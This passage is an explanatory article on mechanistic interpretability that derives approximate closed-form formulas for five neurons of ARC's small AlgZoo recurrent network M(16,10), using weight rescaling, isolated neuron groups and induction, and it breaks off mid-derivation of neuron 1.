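# Deriving closed-form formulas for a small group of neurons in a trained network

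## The recurrent network and the question asked of it

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training automatically adjusts the constants in that arithmetic until the outputs are mostly right, without anyone writing down how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out the network's method from those constants. In favourable cases, researchers can find a formula that takes the network's input and closely approximates the output of a single unit inside it. This is possible when a few units take almost no input from the rest, because researchers can then analyse those few alone.

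*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, includes a small network with 432 constants and sixteen internal units. ARC has derived formulas for five of the units, and a reader can follow every step with pencil and paper.

### Neurons, weights and recurrence

The units are neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a constant, the weight of that connection, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. ARC's network uses ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. A neuron connected to another by a negative weight pushes that neuron's activation towards zero. A connection with a weight close to zero has little effect, and the method depends on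 finding enough such connections.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates the same set of hidden neurons at each step ("hidden" because they sit between input and output). Every hidden neuron computes its new activation from the newest item and from the activations that all the hidden neurons had one step earlier. Let x(t) be the item read at step t, counting from zero, and h(t) the list of activations once the network has read t items. Then ARC's networks follow these rules:

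h(0) = 0

h(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h(t) + W_hi x(t))

logits = W_oh h(n)

W_hi holds the weights from the input to the hidden neurons, W_hh the weights from the hidden neurons to one another, and W_oh the weights from the hidden neurons to the output. ReLU acts on each entry of the list separately. After the last of the n items, the network computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest score. Because the count starts at zero, h(t) depends on x(0) through x(t−1). This offset of one between h(t) and its latest input is easy to miss and appears in every later formula.

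To unroll the network is to write out its steps one after the other, as if each were a separate layer with its own copy of the same weights. Two steps unrolled give

h(2) = ReLU(W_hh ReLU(W_hi x(0)) + W_hi x(1)).

An example with two neurons shows the rules at work. From its study of a trained network of this size, ARC built one by hand that takes two numbers and names the position of the smaller. Call the neurons a and b. Their updates are

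a(t+1) = ReLU(−a(t) + b(t) + x(t))

b(t+1) = ReLU(a(t) − b(t) − x(t))

and the logits are a − b for position 0 and b − a for position 1. Suppose the input is 3, then 1. After the first number a is 3 and b is 0. After the second, a is ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and b is ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The logits are −2 and 2, so the network picks position 1, where the 1 stood. That is correct.

After the first step, a is ReLU(x(0)) and b is ReLU(−x(0)), so a − b equals x(0) whatever the sign of x(0). Substituting this into the second step gives ReLU(x(1) − x(0)) for a and ReLU(x(0) − x(1)) for b. Each activation now depends only on the two input numbers. These formulas also prove that the network is right whenever the two numbers differ, which no number of trial inputs could have proved.

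### The second-argmax task and M(16,10)

ARC trained these networks on the second-argmax task, in which a network reads a sequence of numbers and must identify the position of the second-largest. With two inputs, this is the position of the smaller number. ARC writes M(d,n) for a network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers, so M(16,10) has sixteen hidden neurons and reads ten numbers. It produces ten logits, one per position.

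The network has 432 parameters, the constants that training adjusts. W_hi has 16, one for each neuron, because the input at each step is a single number. W_hh has 16 × 16 = 256, and W_oh has 10 × 16 = 160. *candle-mi 0.1.8*, an independent software library that reimplements ARC's networks, includes a general formula for the same count, d × (1 + d + n), which gives 10 parameters for M(2,2) and 32 for M(4,3).

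M(16,10) has no biases, the constants that neurons in many networks add to their sums regardless of the input. It follows from the update rule that doubling every input doubles every activation and every logit, leaving the order of the logits unchanged. The network's answer therefore depends on the proportions among the ten numbers and not on their overall scale, which suits a task about rank.

The missing biases also make the task harder. The network has to report a position, but its input doesn't include the position, and without biases it has no constant signal from which to build a clock. If it receives only zeros, it stays at zero. Any information it keeps about *when* a number arrived must therefore lie in how that number's traces change over later steps. The network must also remember more than the current answer. In the sequence 4, 9, 7, 12, the second-largest number is 4 after two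 steps and 7 after three. When the 12 arrives, the second-largest becomes 9, which was the largest until then. A network that tracked only the second-largest number would already have lost the 9.

ARC measures success on standard Gaussian inputs, which are numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half of them are negative. M(16,10) outputs the right position 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. It makes a mistake in roughly one sequence out of 21, and a complete account of the network would have to cover those mistakes too.

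### A formula and a label

A closed form for a neuron is an explicit formula for its activation in terms of the network's input, with no reference to other neurons. The expressions ReLU(x(1) − x(0)) and ReLU(x(0) − x(1)) from the two-neuron example are closed forms.

Strictly, every neuron in a network like this already has a closed-form formula. One can unroll the network and substitute each step into the next until only inputs and weights remain, as in the two-step expression for h(2) above. For M(16,10) after ten steps, the result would be ReLUs nested ten deep, with sixteen at each level, and it would explain nothing because it would just be the network written out on one line. A useful closed form therefore also has to be short. Trained weights are never exactly 0 or 1, so one has to round them to get a short formula, which makes the formula approximate.

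A formula describes a neuron more precisely than the more familiar verbal label. Someone who watched neuron 2 of M(16,10) on a few sequences might reasonably label it "detects large numbers". ARC's formula for the same neuron after t steps is approximately max(0, x(0), …, x(t−2)), which is the largest number read so far, excluding the most recent one, or zero if none of those numbers was positive. If the network has just read 2, 5, 3, 8, the formula predicts that neuron 2 should be at about 5 and rise to about 8 at the next step, whereas the label suggests that it should respond to the 8 immediately. The label also doesn't specify how large a number must be, how long the neuron stays active, or whether an 8 makes it twice as active as a 4. The formula specifies all of these. Another advantage is that the formula's error can be measured. The formula is also used to derive the formulas for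 four other neurons.

Labels are still the right tool where the input is too rich for a formula. The standard example in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is a "curve detector", a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to curved lines at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues support the label with seven kinds of evidence, including photographs that excite the neuron, artificial curves drawn to test it, and the pattern of its incoming weights. They concede that this evidence does not fully rule out a response to some other, rare stimulus. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so its label has to be a list. Olah and colleagues point out that such lists quickly become unmanageable. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections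 that one cannot consider separately.

### Where the practice comes from

Researchers developed the hand analysis of neurons and the weights between them around 2020, in work on image models. The analysis relies on each neuron in these models being a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, followed by ReLU. A circuit is a set of neurons, or of combinations of neurons, together with the weights that link them. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) proposed first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights corresponding to machine instructions.

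In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) read an algorithm for detecting curves from the weights of InceptionV1, an image model. They tested this reading by setting the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the same algorithm. Its neurons responded to curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and angles. ARC's hand-built two-neuron network belongs to the same tradition. Researchers usually learn what a neuron in an image model responds to by showing it pictures, and make sense of the weights afterwards. But M(16,10) takes one number at a time, and ARC could derive the formulas directly from the weights.

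In between, researchers in 2023 reverse-engineered small networks trained on arithmetic, especially modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). ARC counts that work among the earlier attempts to understand a network fully, along with studies of networks that match brackets.

ARC published AlgZoo on January 26, 2026. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and fall into four families by task: finding the position of the second-largest number, the position of the median, the median itself, and the longest cycle in a permutation. A permutation is a reordering of a list, and a cycle is a path through the reordering that returns to its start. Recurrent networks handle the first three tasks, and small transformers, the architecture behind large language models, handle the fourth. The collection is large; *candle-mi 0.1.8* loaded 6,960 weight files from it.

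M(16,10) is slightly older than ARC's official collection. Zihao Chen trained and first analysed it before ARC standardised its code, and ARC distributes it with the collection as an example. The collection includes networks with the same architecture from other training runs. ARC expects the default one to be "probably fairly similar" to M(16,10) but has not analysed it, so the formulas hold for one particular set of 432 weights. They do not establish whether training tends to produce the same five neurons again.

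ARC chose tiny models because it thinks the field has put a great deal of effort into partly understanding enormous networks and too little into completely understanding slightly complex ones. ARC argues that networks with a few hundred parameters should become easy to understand before researchers can fully understand a language model with billions, but they are not easy yet. The three second-argmax networks that ARC discusses show how quickly networks become hard to understand as they grow.

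| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(2,2) | 10 | about one error in 13,000 | fully understood |
| M(4,3) | 32 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| M(16,10) | 432 | 95.3% | not fully understood |

"Fully understood" is a strict standard here because it requires deducing the network's accuracy from its weights. A person could meet a looser standard sooner, and people outside ARC set themselves comparable exercises. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, has offered readers small trained networks to reverse-engineer, including one that has to predict how many distinct symbols appear in a sequence of ten. But a group that put substantial effort into going from 32 parameters to 432 did not succeed, which is some evidence that the obstacle is more than a lack of patience.

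### Three questions

To find formulas inside M(16,10) one has to settle which neurons belong together, what each of them computes, and how one knows.

Because the network is recurrent, the group must be identified before its formulas can be derived. Each neuron generally takes input from all sixteen, so a formula for one neuron at step t depends on all sixteen at step t−1. A smaller group can be treated separately if its incoming weights from everything outside the group are close to zero. Its outgoing weights to the rest of the network do not matter, because they do not affect the group's own values.

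Given such a group, one can derive the formulas with algebra by rounding the weights, writing the update for a few neurons instead of sixteen, and looking for an expression that the update preserves from each step to the next.

Knowing whether a formula is right is the hardest of the three. The outside weights are small but not zero, the rounded weights are slightly off, and the errors can build up over ten steps. ARC acknowledges that it has not dealt with these errors. The network's good score doesn't show that a formula is right, because networks can score equally well using different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty recurrent networks all reach 100% accuracy, yet the smallest set of components that passes a fixed threshold for carrying the task has two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Those counts depend on the threshold,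 and the paper also describes networks whose count changes during training while their accuracy stays the same. A formula for a neuron in M(16,10) therefore needs evidence from that neuron's weights and from what happens when someone intervenes on it.

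## Rescaling neurons and finding a group with almost no outside inputs

Searching for weights close to zero is not a reliable way to find weak connections in a ReLU network, because the size of a single weight is a poor measure of a connection's strength. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Multiplying all the weights into a neuron by 10 therefore makes its activation ten times as large, and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 cancels the change, so every other neuron receives the same input as before. This means a connection with a weight of 0.01 may be stronger than one with a weight of 100.

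To rescale a whole recurrent network, one picks a positive constant d for each neuron and writes these constants down the diagonal of a matrix D that has zeros everywhere else. The replacements are

W_hi → D W_hi

W_hh → D W_hh D⁻¹

W_oh → W_oh D⁻¹

where D⁻¹ holds the reciprocals 1/d. Every list of activations h(t) turns into D h(t). In the middle line, D⁻¹ cancels the scaling left over from the previous step and D applies it again to the new activations. In the last line D⁻¹ removes it, so the logits stay the same. For a single weight, the rule is that the weight from neuron k to neuron j changes by the factor d_j/d_k. Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved that a ReLU recurrent network allows no other neuron-by-neuron rescaling. In particular, a neuron must keep the same constant at every step, because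 every step uses the same weights.

### One network, two sets of weights

We can rescale the hand-built two-neuron network that picks the smaller of two numbers, using d = 10 for neuron a and d = 0.1 for neuron b.

| Weight | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| input to a | 1 | 10 |
| input to b | −1 | −0.1 |
| a to a | −1 | −1 |
| b to a | 1 | 100 |
| a to b | 1 | 0.01 |
| b to b | −1 | −1 |
| a to the two logits | 1, −1 | 0.1, −0.1 |
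| b to the two logits | −1, 1 | −10, 10 |

Given the inputs 3 and then 1, the rescaled network has a = 30 and b = 0 after the first number. After the second, a is ReLU(−30 + 0 + 10) = 0 and b is ReLU(0.3 − 0 − 0.1) = 0.2. The logits are −2 and 2, the same as with the original weights.

Someone who looked only at the rescaled column might delete the 0.01 connection from a to b as noise. Then b would be ReLU(−0.1) = 0, and both logits would be 0, so they would not determine an answer. The connection is essential, and it looks negligible only because a's activations are so large and b's are so small.

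Rescaling leaves some quantities in the table unchanged. A neuron's weight to itself is multiplied by d_j/d_j, which is 1, so both self-weights stay at −1. The product of the weights around a loop also stays the same, because each neuron's constant appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. For the loop from a to b and back, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 in the original and 0.01 × 100 = 1 in the rescaled version. The same holds for loops through any number of neurons. Weights also keep their signs, since every d is positive, and a weight of zero stays zero.

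Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, use a related invariant, the product of the weights along a whole path through a network without loops. An unrolled recurrent network has no loops, so the invariant applies here too. The path from the input through a and b to the first logit has the product 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1 before rescaling and 10 × 0.01 × (−10) = −1 after. They study training, where scale matters because gradient descent from two rescaled versions of the same starting network generally follows different routes. By choosing the starting scales well, they matched a baseline's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. The scales in a finished network therefore depend partly on the scales it started with.

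M(16,10) has sixteen neurons and so sixteen free constants. Of its 432 parameters, sixteen can take any size one likes, provided the others adjust.

### Neurons 2 and 4: conventions and findings

ARC standardises a network by scaling each neuron so that its input weight is +1 or −1. Both neurons in M(2,2) can be scaled this way. After scaling, each neuron's self-weight lies between −1 and 0, and its weight to the other neuron is at least 1.

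The scale can also be fixed in other ways. In matrix theory, two matrices related by D W D⁻¹ are called "diagonally similar". *Learning Read-Once Determinants and the Principal Minor Assignment Problem* (2026) sets every entry of one chosen row to 1, except the diagonal entry. If no off-diagonal entry is zero, exactly one matrix in each family of diagonally similar matrices has this form. That result allows negative d, but ReLU requires positive d, so the row's entries would become +1 or −1. *Characterizing and Testing Principal Minor Equivalence of Matrices* (2024) gives a quick test for whether two matrices A and B belong to the same family. The ratio B[j,k]/A[j,k] must equal d_j/d_k wherever A[j,k] is not zero. The test sets one d to 1, finds the others by following the nonzero weights, and checks them against the remaining ratios. For two ReLU networks, the same positive constants must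 also relate the networks' input and output weights.

In M(16,10), neuron 4 fits ARC's convention and neuron 2 does not, because its input weight is close to 0. Turning an input weight of, say, 0.001 into 1 would mean multiplying neuron 2's activation by a thousand and shrinking its weights to other neurons by the same factor, so that it would appear to have no influence on them. Some other weight has to set its scale, and the weight from neuron 4 to neuron 2 is a natural choice. With that weight at +1, the recurrent weights of the pair agree with the rounded values that ARC gives:

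| Recurrent weight | Rounded value | Status of its size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2 | +1 | finding |
| 4 to 2 | +1 | convention (sets the scale of neuron 2) |
| 2 to 4 | −1 | finding, once that scale is set |
| 4 to 4 | −1 | finding |

All four signs are findings. We could instead choose the scaling so that the weight from 2 to 4 is −1, and then the weight of +1 from 4 to 2 would be the finding. The product of these two weights is close to −1 whichever convention we use.

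The near-zero input weight of neuron 2 needs the same care, since a small enough d would make any input weight look small. However, rescaling cannot change the ratio between neuron 2's direct input weight and the product of the weights on the indirect path, from the input to neuron 4 and from there to neuron 2. That ratio is close to 0, so nearly all the information neuron 2 receives about the input comes through neuron 4, one step late. This is why neuron 2's formula leaves out the most recent number.

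### Reading the matrix by rows

Row j of W_hh lists the weights into neuron j, and column k lists the weights out of neuron k. For neurons 2 and 4 to be approximately isolated, the 28 entries in their rows that come from the other fourteen neurons must be close to zero. Their columns can hold any values, and several of those weights are large because other neurons depend heavily on both neurons.

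ARC adds neurons 6 and 7 to the pair, then neuron 1. With the rows and columns in that order, the rounded weights are as follows.

| Into ↓ / from → | input | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
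| other eleven | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | mixed | mostly dense |

Mathematicians call this shape block-triangular. Square blocks run down the diagonal, starting with neurons 2 and 4 together, followed by smaller blocks for 6, 7 and 1, and then the rest. Everything above and to the right of these blocks is close to zero, so influence passes down the table and almost none passes back up. Within the group, only neurons 2 and 4 have loops. The other three don't feed back to themselves, either directly or through each other, so any memory that lasts beyond a few steps has to be held in neurons 2 and 4.

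The table also gives some evidence that this structure is real. We can choose a scale for each of the five neurons, which lets us set the sizes of five weights. These are the input weights of neurons 4, 6, 7 and 1, and the weight from neuron 4 to neuron 2. The sizes of the remaining ten large recurrent weights were not set this way, yet all ten round to 1 or −1.

### A search procedure

ARC noticed its group by inspecting the rescaled weights. This is feasible in a network of sixteen neurons, but a systematic search helps because there are 65,536 possible subsets.

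1. Standardise the weights, so that sizes are comparable.
2. Choose a threshold, drop every recurrent weight below it, and draw an arrow from k to j for each weight that remains.
3. Pick a neuron, add every neuron with an arrow into it, then every neuron with an arrow into those, and stop when nothing new turns up. The result is closed under incoming connections, and it is the smallest closed set that contains the starting neuron.
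4. Repeat from each of the other neurons. Sixteen starts are enough, because every closed set is a union of these smallest ones.
5. Order the neurons so that each set comes before the neurons that depend on it. This puts the matrix in block-triangular form.

With ARC's rounded weights, starting at neuron 4 adds neuron 2 and then stops, which gives the pair. Starting at neuron 6 or 7 adds neuron 2 and then neuron 4. Starting at neuron 1 adds all four of the others. One can also work outwards, as ARC did, by taking the pair as given and looking for neurons that take recurrent input only from it.

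The groups found depend on the threshold. If it is high enough, no arrows remain and every neuron is a closed set of its own. At a threshold of zero, a trained network usually forms a single block of sixteen neurons. A group is more credible if it stays the same over a wide range of thresholds. A closed set also needs at least one neuron with a non-negligible input weight, because the network has no biases and the set's neurons would otherwise stay at zero.

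### Measuring leakage

Even a standardised weight is an imperfect guide, because what leaks into the group is the weight multiplied by the activation it carries. Let s_k be the typical size of neuron k's activation, measured as a root mean square: square the activation at every step of many sample sequences, take the average, and take the square root of that. For a neuron j inside the group and a neuron k outside it, a sensible measure of leakage is

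|W_hh[j,k]| × s_k / s_j.

Summing this over all outside neurons k gives the leakage into neuron j, and the largest leakage into any member can serve as the measure for the whole group. Rescaling doesn't change this measure, because the factor d_j/d_k in the weight cancels the changes in s_k and s_j. In the two-neuron example, s_a is ten times larger and s_b ten times smaller than before, which offsets the misleading weight of 0.01 from a to b and restores the connection's original importance.

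Suppose, as an invented example, that neuron 2 has a typical activation of 1 and receives input from two outside neurons. One has a typical activation of 0.2 and a weight of 0.05, so it contributes 0.01. The other has a typical activation of 4 and a weight of 0.02, so it contributes 0.08, eight times as much despite its smaller weight. The total leakage is 9% of neuron 2's typical activation. This is an upper limit on the typical size of the combined outside input, which is often smaller because positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

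If one chooses D so that every neuron has a typical activation of 1, the off-diagonal entries of W_hh become the leakage values themselves, up to sign. That makes it the better scale for the search, while ARC's scale, with its round numbers, is better for deriving formulas. (A neuron that never switches on has s = 0 and has to be left out beforehand.)

An average over all steps can hide problems at individual steps, so the measure is worth computing separately for each one. Neuron 4, for example, responds when a new number exceeds all the earlier ones, which by the tenth number happens in only about one sequence in ten. Its typical activation late in the sequence is therefore small, and a stray weight that would hardly affect neuron 2 could affect neuron 4 considerably. The measure also doesn't capture how leakage builds up as the pair feeds its own values back to itself.

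ARC's post reports "no strong connections" into the pair from other neurons and rounds the outside weights to 0 without giving their sizes. This is enough to say that the pair gets approximately no input from other neurons, but not to give a percentage.

### Clustering a network by its weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tried to automate the search for separable groups in larger networks. They turned each network into a graph whose edges carry the absolute values of the weights, then used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, to split the neurons into twelve clusters. They scored each split by its n-cut, which is the sum, over all twelve clusters, of the edge weight crossing a cluster's boundary divided by the total edge weight at its neurons. A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated. To check that a score wasn't just due to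 having many small weights, they shuffled the weights within each layer fifty times and clustered the results.

Image classifiers with four hidden layers, trained without a penalty on large weights, had lower n-cuts than all fifty of their shuffles in every run on two standard datasets. Six larger networks trained on the ImageNet photographs also had lower n-cuts than nearly all of their shuffles, but small convolutional networks mostly did not. The clusters are still only weakly separated. In the handwritten-digit networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and then pruned of 90% of their weights, the average n-cut was 8.35, against 9.25 for the shuffles. Dividing by twelve shows that about 70% of the weight at an average cluster's neurons leads out of the cluster, compared with 77% after shuffling. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks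 Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

These clusters are not isolated groups, and the method would probably have missed ARC's group. The graph is undirected, so a large outgoing weight counts against a cluster as much as a large incoming one. The four weights within the pair of neurons 2 and 4 add up to 4 in absolute value, while the pair's weights to neurons 6, 7 and 1 alone add up to 5. By that standard the pair is badly separated, even though it receives almost no input from other neurons. Filan and colleagues did sometimes find small groups that were almost disconnected from the rest, which pushed the n-cut close to zero. They retrained those networks until the groups were gone, because they wanted a score that reflected most of the network.

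They also ran into the rescaling problem when they rewarded networks for clusterability during training. Shrinking some weights and enlarging others could have raised the reward without making the network any more modular. To prevent this, they rescaled each hidden neuron after every training step so that its incoming weights and bias had a fixed overall size.

Their shuffling test also works for M(16,10). If half of its recurrent weights were close to zero and scattered at random, the chance that all 28 outside inputs to a given pair of neurons were close to zero would be 1 in 2²⁸, or about 1 in 270 million. There are 120 possible pairs, so the chance of finding any such pair would be roughly 1 in 2 million. Luck is a poor explanation for the pair unless far more than half of the weights are negligible, and ARC describes most of the other eleven neurons as more densely connected.

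One of their experiments suggests why such groups form. Some networks had to add two digits shown side by side, so they could process each half of the picture independently. These networks separated more clearly from their shuffles than networks shown two digits of the same kind. Finding the largest number so far likewise requires nothing from the rest of the second-argmax computation.

Grouping neurons by what they do gives yet another division. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) clusters units by their similarity and warns that a module in the graph-theory sense can differ from a functional module. In informal notes on work in progress, Martin Keane, a reader who took up M(16,10) after ARC released it, sorted its neurons by behaviour and by the recurrence matrix into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", with neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. Neurons 2 and 4 are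 ARC's pair, but neuron 9 is not among ARC's five. He also found that removing almost any neuron hurts accuracy badly, so a group can receive almost no outside input and still be indispensable to the rest of the network.

### Simplifying the hidden state automatically

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a more ambitious system that aims to turn a trained network into a Python program. MIPS searches for a very small recurrent network with perfect test accuracy on a task, simplifies its weights, translates its hidden states into whole numbers or bits, and then looks for short formulas that link them.

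The simplification relies on a larger family of transformations than ReLU permits. If the update is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant with no ReLU applied to the result, one can replace the hidden state h with Ah and W_hh with A W_hh A⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A. A need not be diagonal, so it can mix neurons. MIPS chooses A to put W_hh in Jordan normal form, which splits the hidden state into blocks that do not affect one another. It later rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

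For the task of summing the last five numbers, the program extracted without the simplification uses five variables and constants such as 198, 472 and 483. With the simplification, the extracted program stores the last five numbers, moves each along by one place at every step, and adds them up.

In an affine network, a change of coordinates will usually produce isolated groups whether or not the individual neurons form any. This doesn't work with ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons before it gives a different result from mixing them after it. The only coordinate changes ReLU allows are renumbering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. An isolated group in M(16,10) therefore reflects how training arranged the neurons.

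MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 when shown examples of the same tasks, but failed 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS did not solve the tasks of finding the running maximum and running minimum of a list of integers, and the running maximum is what neurons 2 and 4 together track. Michaud and colleagues attribute MIPS's failures mainly to noise and non-linearity that blur the hidden states, and to networks that store information in continuous quantities, whereas MIPS is designed for a finite set of states. M(16,10) takes arbitrary real numbers as input and has to store them, so its hidden states do not form a finite set.

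## Deriving the formulas of five neurons by induction

Once the weights from outside go to zero, neurons 2 and 4 of M(16,10) form a small network of their own. Write h₂(t) for the activation of neuron 2 after t steps, h₄(t) for that of neuron 4, and so on. With the rounded weights from ARC, their updates are

h₂(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t))

h₄(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − h₂(t) − h₄(t))

with both activations starting at zero. The formulas that follow are exact for these rounded weights and approximate for the trained network.

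### The pair computes a maximum

Neither update depends on h₂ and h₄ separately. Only their sum appears, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the pair carries a single number from one step to the next. Call that sum s(t). Adding the two updates gives

s(t+1) = ReLU(s(t)) + ReLU(x(t) − s(t)).

The first term is easy, because a sum of two ReLU outputs is never negative and ReLU leaves it alone. For the second term ARC uses the identity

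ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

If a is larger than b, both sides equal a − b. If it isn't, both sides are 0. With a = x(t) and b = s(t), the sum becomes

s(t+1) = s(t) + max(x(t), s(t)) − s(t) = max(x(t), s(t)).

At each step, the pair keeps the larger of the newest number and the value it already had, as a person would when looking for the largest number in a long list.

Let R(t) be the running maximum, max(0, x(0), …, x(t−1)), with R(0) = 0. We can show by induction that s(t) = R(t) at every step. At the start, s(0) and R(0) are both 0. If s(t) = R(t), then s(t+1) = max(x(t), R(t)), which is R(t+1) by definition. The equality therefore carries over from each step to the next, so it holds for sequences of any length.

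The individual formulas follow by putting R(t) back into the two updates. Neuron 2 becomes ReLU(R(t)) = R(t) at step t+1, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x(t) − R(t)) = R(t+1) − R(t). Counting from t instead of t+1, for every t from 1 onwards,

h₂(t) = R(t−1) = max(0, x(0), …, x(t−2))

h₄(t) = R(t) − R(t−1).

Neuron 2 holds the largest of the numbers before the last one. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the last number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't exceed it.

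The identity can be rearranged as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), where the first b is outside the ReLU. A neuron applies ReLU to its whole sum, so one neuron can't hold b and also add the excess of a over b in the same step. The work is therefore split between two neurons. Neuron 4 computes the excess and neuron 2 adds it one step later, which causes neuron 2's delay. Neuron 2's own ReLU has no effect because its sum is never negative.

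Because of the zero in R(t), neurons 2 and 4 both stay at zero if all the numbers so far are negative, and their activations are the same after −0.1 as after −5. For standard Gaussian inputs this is mostly a problem early in the sequence, since the chance that all ten numbers are negative is 1 in 1,024.

### Five numbers through the pair

Suppose the network reads 0.5, −0.3, 1.2, 0.8 and 2.0. The table gives the sum inside each ReLU, the resulting activation, and the value from the formula.

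| t | Number just read | Sum into neuron 2 | Neuron 2 | R(t−1) | Sum into neuron 4 | Neuron 4 | R(t) − R(t−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.8 | 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |
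| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 − 1.2 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 |

The third number, 1.2, exceeds the old maximum of 0.5 by 0.7, so neuron 4 goes to 0.7 while neuron 2 stays at 0.5. At the next step, neuron 2 adds these two values and reaches 1.2. The network reads 0.8 at that same step, and because 0.8 is not a new maximum, neuron 4 returns to zero.

All ten activations in the table match the formulas. They had to, because the proof used the same rounded weights, so the table only checks the algebra. To find out whether the trained neurons take nearly the same values, one has to run the trained network.

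For Gaussian inputs, the t-th number is the largest so far with probability 1/t, and the largest of t numbers is positive with probability 1 − 1/2ᵗ. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over the ten steps gives the expected number of steps on which neuron 4 is active, about 2.2. In a typical sequence, it is active on two or three steps, mostly early ones.

### Neurons 6 and 7: how far the newest number falls short

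With the rounded weights, the updates of neurons 7 and 6 are

h₇(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t) − x(t))

h₆(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) − x(t)).

Neither neuron feeds back into itself or into the pair, so their formulas don't require a new induction. They follow from substituting the formulas already proved and applying the identity again.

For neuron 7, h₂(t) + h₄(t) is R(t). The update is ReLU(R(t) − x(t)), which equals max(R(t), x(t)) − x(t), or R(t+1) − x(t). Counting from t,

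h₇(t) = R(t) − x(t−1).

This is the distance from the newest number up to the running maximum. If the newest number is a positive record, the distance is zero.

Neuron 7 is the mirror image of neuron 4. The sum inside neuron 4's ReLU is x(t) − R(t), and the sum inside neuron 7's is the same with the sign reversed. At most one of them can be active at a time, and h₄(t) − h₇(t) recovers the signed difference x(t−1) − R(t−1). Adding neuron 2, which is R(t−1), leaves

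h₂(t) + h₄(t) − h₇(t) = x(t−1).

These three neurons together hold the newest number exactly, including its sign, even though no activation can be negative. The hand-built two-neuron network used the same trick when its a − b equalled x(0). The formula also agrees with what a reader, Keane, found by studying the model's behaviour. Keane commented on ARC's post that neuron 7 "does a fairly pure comparison with the running max val".

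Neuron 6 differs from neuron 7 only in lacking the connection from neuron 4. Without that connection, its source for the maximum is neuron 2 alone, and neuron 2 is one step behind. At step t neuron 2 holds R(t−1), which covers x(0) to x(t−2). Neuron 6 compares that with x(t), the number arriving now, and x(t−1) falls into the gap between them:

h₆(t+1) = ReLU(R(t−1) − x(t)) = max(R(t−1), x(t)) − x(t).

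Counting from t instead, as ARC does,

h₆(t) = max(0, x(0), …, x(t−3), x(t−1)) − x(t−1).

The list skips x(t−2), so its maximum is a leave-one-out maximum. We write this kind of maximum as L(t, k), the largest of zero and the first t numbers when x(k) is left out. If there is no position k yet, nothing is left out and L(t, k) equals R(t). Neuron 6 is L(t, t−2) − x(t−1). Neuron 2 also uses a leave-one-out maximum, because R(t−1) leaves out the last of the first t numbers and so equals L(t, t−1).

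### Neuron 1 and the cancellation

Neuron 1 takes input from all four of the others:

h₁(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t) + h₆(t) − h₇(t) − x(t)).

The first four terms look like an arbitrary mixture until one writes out their formulas.

h₂(t) + h₄(t) = R(t)

h₆(t) = L(t, t−2) − x(t−1)

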